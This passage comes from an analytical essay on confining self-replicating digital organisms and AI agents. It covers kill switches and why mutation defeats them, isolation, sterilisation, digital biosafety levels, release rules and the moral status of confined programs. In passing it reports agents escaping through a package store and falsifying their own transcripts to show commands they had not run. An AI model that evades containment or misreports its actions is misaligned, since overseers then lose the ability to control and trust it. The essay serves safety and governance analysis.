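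Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, makes the more practical suggestion that regulators should buy an "option" to prevent irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood. In finance, an investor who buys an option can act later but doesn't have to. For self-copying software, the option might be a record of where every copy runs and a tested way to shut them all down. If the risk turns out to be trivial, people have lost only the cost of the records and tests. But they have to buy the option before release, because it is worthless once nobody can find the copies.

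Artificial life researchers had faced a similar problem with protocells, tiny cell-like entities that would assemble themselves from simple chemicals and evolve. They were discussing precautions before they had any protocells to confine. *The ethics of protocells* (Bedau and Parke, 2009) collects essays on the subject, including one by Parke and Bedau on the precautionary principle and its critics and one by Bedau and Mark Triant on the social and ethical implications of artificial cells. Half the chapters came from workshops that the editors had organised as part of an EU-funded project on artificial cell evolution.

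In their preface, written in 2008, Bedau and Parke said success was expected within a few years, which proved too optimistic. The early discussion took little effort, whereas a ban would have stopped years of chemistry to prevent harm from things nobody could yet make.

Protocells would also need confinement more than Tierra's organisms do, because they would live on simple substances in their environment and wouldn't depend on a simulator. AI agents are more like protocells in this respect, since anyone can rent the computers they need.

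### Keeping programs in

The simplest safeguard is to run evolving programs on a machine with no outside connections. This hardly affects most research on digital organisms, because it needs no network. But it would have ruled out Ray's internet experiment, and it rules out anything that has to work in the outside world. *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) makes this point about evolving physical objects. Researchers could isolate such experiments as biologists isolate dangerous germs, but robot companions, waste-eating organisms and medical nano-robots would be useless in isolation. OpenAI's agents had a milder version of the problem, since the package store they needed was also their way out.

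Isolation works well even if the population adapts, because mutations can't connect the machine to a network. Partial progress toward escape also doesn't help an organism on an isolated machine make more copies of itself, so selection doesn't favor it. But isolation depends on people, and it fails if somebody connects the machine or carries a program out on a memory stick and runs it.

Ray also suggested breeding programs in his reserve and "neutering" them before people used them outside. This would barely hinder research, because the fertile programs would stay in the reserve. It is also hard for evolution to undo, since a program that leaves no copies has no descendants for selection to act on.

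The neutering has to be thorough, though, because one mutation could restore copying if the breeder disabled it by changing a single instruction. Deleting the whole copying routine is safer, since many instructions would have to reappear together. Even that might not be enough if the sterile program runs beside fertile ones. Tierra's parasites had no copying routine, and they reproduced by running a neighbour's.

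Deleting a copying routine would do little to stop an AI agent that can write a new one. Denying the agent access to its own weights would keep it from reproducing. A company can try to do this for a private model, but nobody can do it for a model whose weights are already public.

### Stopping a population that is growing

Eiben and colleagues were most worried about "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features. Where isolation isn't possible, they wanted a kill switch that would let human supervisors shut the system down. They also described a "freeze switch", which would stop evolution once the objects had the properties people wanted, without destroying them. Either switch would put very little burden on harmless research.

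A kill switch may not work on an evolving population if it depends on the programs responding to a shutdown command. Suppose 10 million copies are running, and one in a million has a mutation that stops it from responding. The switch stops all but about ten. Their descendants inherit the mutation, so the same command won't stop them either. Cutting the power avoids this problem, but only works if someone knows where all the copies are running.

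*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper that Eiben co-wrote, proposes centralised reproduction, in which robots could reproduce only in a facility with 3D printers and assembly equipment. Staff could count the robots, limit daily production, test new robots before release and stop evolution by closing the facility.

This assumes that reproduction needs equipment that robots can't get elsewhere. That is reasonable for robots, but any computer can copy a small program. Large AI models are an intermediate case, because anyone can copy public weights but only powerful hardware can run them. Müller and colleagues want centralised control over AI reproduction as well. This would be difficult for open-weight models and would take away many researchers' freedom to modify them.

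Centralised reproduction would also be unworkable for confined digital organisms. At the speed Ofria and Wilke report, an Avida population produces about 200 million offspring a day. People couldn't approve each one, so a sensible rule would have to exempt populations that can't leave their virtual machine.

Evolving robots might get round the controls, too. *Robot Evolution* considers it very unlikely that they would reproduce outside the facility, and suggests making them depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. A more realistic danger is that they would stop sharing data with the people monitoring them. A compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, could partly solve this.

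Safeguards might fail because of the people who operate them. If some robots happened to evolve big eyes or endearing sounds, someone might give them extra energy or let them reproduce. The person in charge of the kill switch might also be too fond of them to use it. If people spared appealing robots more often, selection would favour the traits that made them appealing.

The paper also considers giving robots values that make them safe, such as no desire to reproduce outside the facility. A mutation could remove such a value, and a robot without it might leave more offspring, so people would have to screen every new robot. Another suggestion is to use computer models to predict where evolution is heading. *Robot Evolution* concedes that this is beyond current technology, but points out that weather forecasts are useful without being accurate in every detail.

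### Checking programs before release

In 2026, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposed several rules for evolving software. One is a limit on replication rates modelled on R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if this number is below 1. For a program, the equivalent would be the number of new copies each copy makes before someone deletes it.

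A regulator couldn't measure this number once and rely on it, because it depends on where the program runs. Suppose each copy tries to enter 20 machines before somebody deletes it. On a test network where 2% of machines are vulnerable, each copy makes 0.4 new copies on average, so the program dies out. On a network where 10% are vulnerable, each copy makes two on average, and the program spreads. The number would also rise if the program evolved to enter more kinds of machine, so a regulator setting a limit would need a wide safety margin and repeated tests.

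Ulrich also proposes tiered "digital biosafety levels", a public register of vulnerabilities for self-modifying code, and regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators can try out rules and adjust them. Biologists already use four biosafety levels, which range from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed rooms and full-body suits. A digital version could require only a virtual machine for Avida and an isolated computer for self-copying programs in ordinary machine code. It could reserve much stricter controls for AI agents that can exploit security flaws, so that the expense would fall mainly on the riskiest work.

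It is hard to decide which level a changing population belongs to, because a complex ability can appear in a single generation, as it did in Avida. It would be safer to assign levels by what the surrounding system lets programs do, such as open files or use a network, than by what the programs could do when last inspected.

Ulrich supports these proposals with three scenarios involving self-modifying coding agents, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading bots with legal standing. In them, software acquires money for computing, emotional influence over people, and legal leverage without reaching general intelligence. The chatbots raise the same worry as the lovable robots. Such scenarios can help regulators spot gaps in their rules, but they don't show how likely the events are.

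Rana and Singh would examine the whole system in which an AI model works, to see whether it contains a functioning evolutionary loop. Their assessment covers five properties. Applying them to three familiar cases gives roughly these results:

| Property | Tierra | The 1988 worm | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new instances by itself | Yes | Yes | None reported |
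| Passes on code, memories or tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, through messages and stored files |
| Produces variation | Yes | No | Yes, in techniques |
| Faces selection | Yes | No, because the copies didn't vary | Not among the agents themselves |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three has all five properties, yet the worm and the agents both did harm. An evolvability assessment can therefore add to ordinary security testing but not replace it. Rana and Singh hold the same view.

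They would link the results to rules for release. An AI system would not be allowed to rent its own cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to run in a sandbox. Developers would need to be able to revoke each version and show in tests that shutdown works. They would also keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and models descended from earlier ones. An independent system would log risky actions, which seems especially sensible after OpenAI's agents made their own transcripts show commands they hadn't run.

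Rana and Singh would require the record-keeping only from developers of "high-impact agentic systems", so most artificial life research would be exempt. For the developers it covers, the assessment could quickly go out of date. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its prompt, skills and memory during a single run. A system might gain one of the five properties within days of being assessed without it. Revoking a version also won't stop a copy on a stranger's computer that never checks whether the version is still valid.

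### Has anyone adopted such a rule?

Rana and Singh write that many current frameworks for governing AI focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and cybersecurity. They cite the European Union's AI Act and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their view, these don't by themselves identify when an AI system has become an evolving population. They name no regulator or research body that requires an evolvability assessment, but their letter is short and doesn't survey the law.

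The preamble to the AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. That requirement could lead a company to test for self-replication, but it doesn't set a biosafety level or limit copying. Laws against computer misuse, such as the one under which Robert Morris was convicted in the United States, mostly punish people after the damage is done.

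Governments have gone further in biology by building the Rio principle into the objective of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, according to training material from the Biosafety Clearing-House. But the treaty defines a living organism as a biological entity, so it doesn't cover software.

The proposal with the broadest support is a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Boudry favours it, as do Müller and colleagues. A ban would barely restrict confined research, so it could be worthwhile even if the risk is low. Lawmakers would still have to define "release", because a company's agent that starts a copy of itself on a rented server has arguably already been released.

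## What would people owe to digital organisms that they keep confined?

Most precautions against escape would involve confining, sterilising or deleting the organisms. If a digital organism had moral status, meaning that its interests counted for their own sake, some of these precautions could wrong it. Nobody has yet shown that any digital organism has interests.

### What in the computer would be alive?

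Langton, who named the field of artificial life, thought that life is a process. In his view, a living system would be just as alive if other parts took over the roles of its molecules, so life could in principle run in a computer. He also argued that any definition of life broad enough to cover every known organism would cover some computer processes.

The philosopher Eric Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, replied that nobody had said clearly what the living thing would be. He was willing to consider organisms built from chemicals, or even from nuts and bolts, but was more doubtful that anyone could make one just by programming a computer. He went through what such an organism might be.

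If a digital organism is a pattern of information, like the program that a company copyrights rather than any one copy of it, then it never changes, whereas living things grow, feed and die. Olson compares calling a program alive to calling the elephant species a living thing, as if the species itself ate and slept. An elephant also embodies patterns of information, and if those were alive, there would be a weightless elephant as well as the five-ton one.

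The same problem arises if a digital organism is instead an electrical process, because an elephant's metabolism is also a process. If the metabolism were itself a living thing, there would be two elephants where we thought there was one.

Some researchers say that digital organisms live in a virtual world with its own laws of nature. Olson asks why a program should create such a world if a novel doesn't. Nobody thinks that Tolkien created real hobbits or is responsible for their suffering. Programs are more detailed than novels, but adding detail to a description doesn't make the things it describes real.

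The remaining possibility is that a digital organism is a material object, which Olson considers the most defensible answer. It would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon inside the computer, and it would die when the program stopped. He calls this view bold but not obviously absurd. It is hard to apply to Tierra, where all the organisms share one real processor. An 80-instruction organism has little hardware to itself beyond the memory that holds its 400 bits of code and the record of its virtual processor.

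Farmer and Belin would object to the emphasis on material. They point out that our bodies replace most of their cells many times, so life must lie in the pattern rather than in particular atoms. Olson can accept that the pattern makes an elephant alive and still hold that the elephant is the thing that has the pattern.

What counts as killing a digital organism depends on what the organism is. If it is an abstract pattern, deleting a copy does not harm it. If it is a piece of hardware, switching off the computer kills it, and loading a saved file on another machine creates a new organism. If it is a process, stopping the program ends it or perhaps only interrupts it. Saving a population to disk could therefore preserve the organisms or only keep a record of them after they die.

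### Why being alive may not matter

Even a living digital organism might have no moral status. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) discuss a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2010 with an entirely synthetic genome. They disagree with the many commentators who assumed that creating artificial life was a morally serious step in itself. People usually ascribe moral status to beings because of mental capacities, such as consciousness, feeling pleasure and pain, or reasoning. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill the bacteria on their skin or the weeds in their garden.

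On a common view in biology, a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. If every organism has an interest in functioning well, and interests deserve protection, then every evolved organism deserves some protection, including bacteria. Douglas and colleagues reject this argument because they find its conclusion implausible for bacteria. It seems even less plausible for the parasites in Tierra, which are programs of 45 instructions that can't copy themselves on their own. These parasites also descend from a long line of selected ancestors, so anyone who accepted the argument would owe them something too.

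In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024), the artificial life researcher Olaf Witkowski and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel are more open to valuing life without a mind. They say that if we found microbes on another planet, we wouldn't wipe them out as casually as we treat pneumonia. That may be only because alien microbes would be useful to science, but it might also be because they would be unique and remarkable. Artificial life could be remarkable in the same way.

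This is a reason to preserve kinds of organism, but not to keep every individual running. A file on a disk preserves Tierra's parasites at almost no cost and no risk. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel are uneasy about treating copyable beings as less valuable, because people might come to treat some humans as replaceable too. That worry applies more strongly to beings with minds than to Tierra's parasites.

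### Do creators owe more than strangers?

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns artificial beings that do have the right capacities. It has four steps:

1. Moral status probably doesn't depend on what a being consists of. Its psychological and social capacities matter more.
2. An artificial being could have those capacities.
3. Owing its existence to people would not lower its status.
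4. People who voluntarily bring a vulnerable, dependent being into existence owe it more than strangers do.

If all four are right, the makers of such a being would have special duties to it, somewhat like a parent's duties to a child.

What a being is made of could still matter indirectly, if only living tissue can be conscious. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel concede that artificial systems might never be conscious on conservative theories of consciousness, while some might be already on liberal ones. The second step of the argument is therefore the least secure. The argument is about what would follow if an artificial being had a mind, and it gives no reason to think that Avida's organisms have one.

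The claim about origin is better supported. Douglas and colleagues imagine a "swamp person" who arose by chance from the primordial soup but is otherwise just like anyone else. Learning where she came from wouldn't change what we owe her. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) similarly argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if some relevant difference between them explains it, and that having a human maker is not a relevant difference.

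Parents can't excuse neglecting a child by pointing out that the child wouldn't otherwise exist, and the same objection applies to a maker who might say this about a digital organism. Like children, and unlike friends or employees, artificial beings never agreed to become dependent on anyone.

People who create digital organisms may be responsible for what the organisms' descendants become, even though they didn't design them. Ray wrote only Tierra's ancestor, but parents don't design their children either, and Ray had far more control than a parent. He set the mutation rate, the supply of processor time and the rules for which organisms died. In *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Samir Chopra (2015) quotes Schwitzgebel as saying that if his AI wanted things that were bad for it, he would probably be partly to blame and would have to do something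 about it. The same goes for someone who sets up an environment in which such desires evolve.

The comparison with parents settles little about confinement. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also mention the duties of pet owners, employers and gods, and these duties differ. A good owner may neuter a cat and keep it indoors, but it would be a crime for a parent to do the same to a child. Which comparison fits a digital organism depends on what kind of mind it has.

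### Why start before anything can suffer?

Thiel and colleagues want to study these questions before anyone builds a creature that can suffer. They compare the makers of artificial worlds to the creators in the Book of Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*, whose creatures demand to know why they must suffer. They write that anyone who makes a world with sentient beings in it has a duty to avoid or at least minimise those beings' suffering. That duty applies while the maker is setting up the world, so waiting until something is in pain would be too late.

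One of their examples is close to current practice. Ethics committees encourage biologists to replace laboratory animals with models where possible. A simulated mouse for testing painkillers would be more useful the more closely it reproduced a real mouse's reactions. If it reproduced them perfectly, it might also feel pain, in which case the replacement would have moved the suffering into the computer.

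They don't call for immediate rules. If no artificial organism has moral status yet, ethicists could keep a "watching brief" and review the field from time to time. If some do, university ethics committees might have to approve the experiments, as they already do for animal research. The proposal would take little effort, but reviewers would need to know what to look for, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

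Public reaction would be a poor substitute for such a test. In *On the Mutual Influence of Human and Artificial Life*, Furlan, Medvet and colleagues gave 36 volunteers five minutes each, during which they could feed or kill colourful digital worms. None of the volunteers planned to treat the worms badly, and feeding made up more than 70% of their actions. People who thought the worms could suffer tended to feed more and kill less. Those who killed worms mostly said they did so out of curiosity, by mistake, or because they disliked a worm's traits.

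Each worm's brain was a neural network with 13 neurons besides its inputs, so suffering seems very unlikely. The volunteers' beliefs probably depended more on how the worms looked and moved. A creature with a richer mind and no visible body might get much less sympathy. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel therefore want designers to make systems that evoke about as much concern as they deserve.

Schwitzgebel (2019) warns in *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* that people will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells" if they give rights to machines that don't deserve them, and will commit the moral equivalent of slavery and murder if they deny rights to machines that do. To avoid this dilemma, he and Garza propose not creating AI whose claim to human-like status is unclear.

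Designers can follow that advice more easily than people who run evolution experiments, who don't decide in advance what will evolve. But the experimenters can limit the size of the programs and stop a run that approaches the limit, which would also make the programs less dangerous.

### Where safety and welfare conflict

Deleting a Tierra population is the easy case, because the organisms search for patterns, copy instructions and divide, and none of this is a reason to think they feel anything. Tierra's reaper already kills them throughout the run. If someone deletes the whole population because they suspect a flaw in the virtual machine, the only loss is scientific, and a backup would prevent it.

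Tiny degrees of moral status could add up. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that status may come in degrees, and an Avida population can produce about 200 million offspring a day. If each counted for a millionth as much as a mouse, a day's offspring would count for as much as 200 mice. It is much more likely that programs this simple count for nothing. But because the population stays the same size, about as many organisms die each day as are born. If they could suffer, the main ethical problem might be running evolution on them at all, and confining them would be minor by comparison.

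Sterilising useful organisms, as Ray suggested, is harder to judge. An organism without feelings would lose nothing, but an animal-like one might suffer if it still had the drive to reproduce. Its breeders could try to remove that drive along with the ability.

The same remedy looks sinister for a being with a human-like mind. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that people will be tempted to build human-grade AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. Such a being wouldn't complain about sterilisation, and its makers might take that as permission. But its contentment would be weak evidence that the treatment is fair, because its makers would have designed it to be content.

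Confining a digital creature that can suffer isn't necessarily cruel. A fish loses nothing by being unable to live on land, and a creature whose code runs only on a virtual machine couldn't live outside it. Ray imagined people keeping ecosystems in "digital aquariums" for company and beauty. Keepers could give the creatures space, variety and companions without connecting the aquarium to a network.

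A precaution raises a moral problem when it requires keepers to hurt a digital organism or end a life that was going well. Even then, keepers can pause the organism, save its exact state and decide later, which they couldn't do with an animal. This only works while all the copies are on machines the keepers control. If the organisms have spread to strangers' computers, people may have to delete them wherever they find them, so confining them from the start can be kinder as well as safer.

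| What the creature has | Deleting it | Sterilising it | Confining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody |
| Pleasure and pain | Ends a life that might have been good | Can frustrate a drive | Can be harmless in suitable surroundings |
| A human-like mind with plans of its own | Comparable to killing a person | Takes away an important choice | Comparable to imprisonment |

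The conflict therefore begins at about the point where a creature can feel pleasure or pain, or perhaps slightly earlier. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a being that thinks and perceives consciously but never feels pleasure or pain, and they think it arguably has some moral status too. Wherever the threshold is, good keepers could probably avoid most of the conflict for creatures at the level of animals.

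People couldn't give confined digital organisms everything that persons are owed, because confinement takes away freedoms that persons deserve. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that might be persons but probably aren't. Treating them as full equals would mean letting them reproduce, earn money, vote and keep their affairs private. He thinks that giving them such liberty without close monitoring and control would substantially increase existential risk. The right to reproduce is especially difficult because a human family grows by about one child a year at most, whereas a program might make thousands of copies in a day, each with the same rights. Even someone who firmly believed in rights for artificial persons would have reason to limit their number.

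### Should artificial life succeed organic life?

Farmer and Belin doubted the assumption behind all of this, that organic life should keep its place. They wrote that humans may be the first species to create its own successor. No species has lasted forever, and they saw no reason why ours should. If people did the job well, the successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures" far wiser than their makers. They thought that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism". They compared humanity to the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, who are proud of what their telepathic children will achieve and sad that they can't take part.

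Many of Ray's colleagues hoped that artificial life would replace organic life and spread through the universe. Some wanted immortality, and others wanted to turn nearly all matter into living matter. They called the replacement a natural next step and argued that evolution had changed carriers before, first from clays to DNA and its relatives, and then from genes to culture.

*Living Together* disputes both precedents. Ray thought that whatever came before DNA and its relatives, their arrival was more the origin of life than a handover from something earlier. Culture didn't replace genetic evolution either, since people still have genes and culture is a layer added to them. He hesitated to trust human culture to create a bright future, given the misery and destruction it was causing. He preferred to trust organic evolution, which had made the rainforest, and to keep artificial evolution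 in cyberspace, where people could enjoy it without replacing themselves. Organic life could still reach other planets with the help of intelligent machines that don't replicate.

He acted on this preference in 1994, when, according to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, he presented two plans at the same conference, one to protect rainforest in Costa Rica and one to release Tierra on the internet. He saw the plans as complementary because each would increase the diversity of a different kind of life.

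Neither side's appeal to nature is convincing. Extinction is natural, but that doesn't make it good, and organic evolution produced smallpox as well as the rainforest. Ray's point about culture is more persuasive, because it shows that a new kind of evolution can add to an old one without replacing it. Siding with him for now also makes practical sense, because people can decide later to release confined artificial life, but nobody could bring back the organic life it had displaced.

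The dispute changes what counts as a bad outcome. Ray would consider the replacement of organic life a loss even if the successors were happy and wise. On Farmer and Belin's view, the same future might be humanity's greatest achievement, and confining artificial life forever might be the loss. Moral status matters most here, because if the successors felt nothing, the universe could be full of copying and problem-solving that nobody enjoyed, and it is hard to see why that would be glorious.

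On both views, if programs escaped by accident onto an open network, selection would favour the ones that copy themselves and avoid deletion, whether or not they were wise, happy or even conscious. Farmer and Belin hoped people would shape their successors with care, and feared that careless makers would get cold and malevolent ones.
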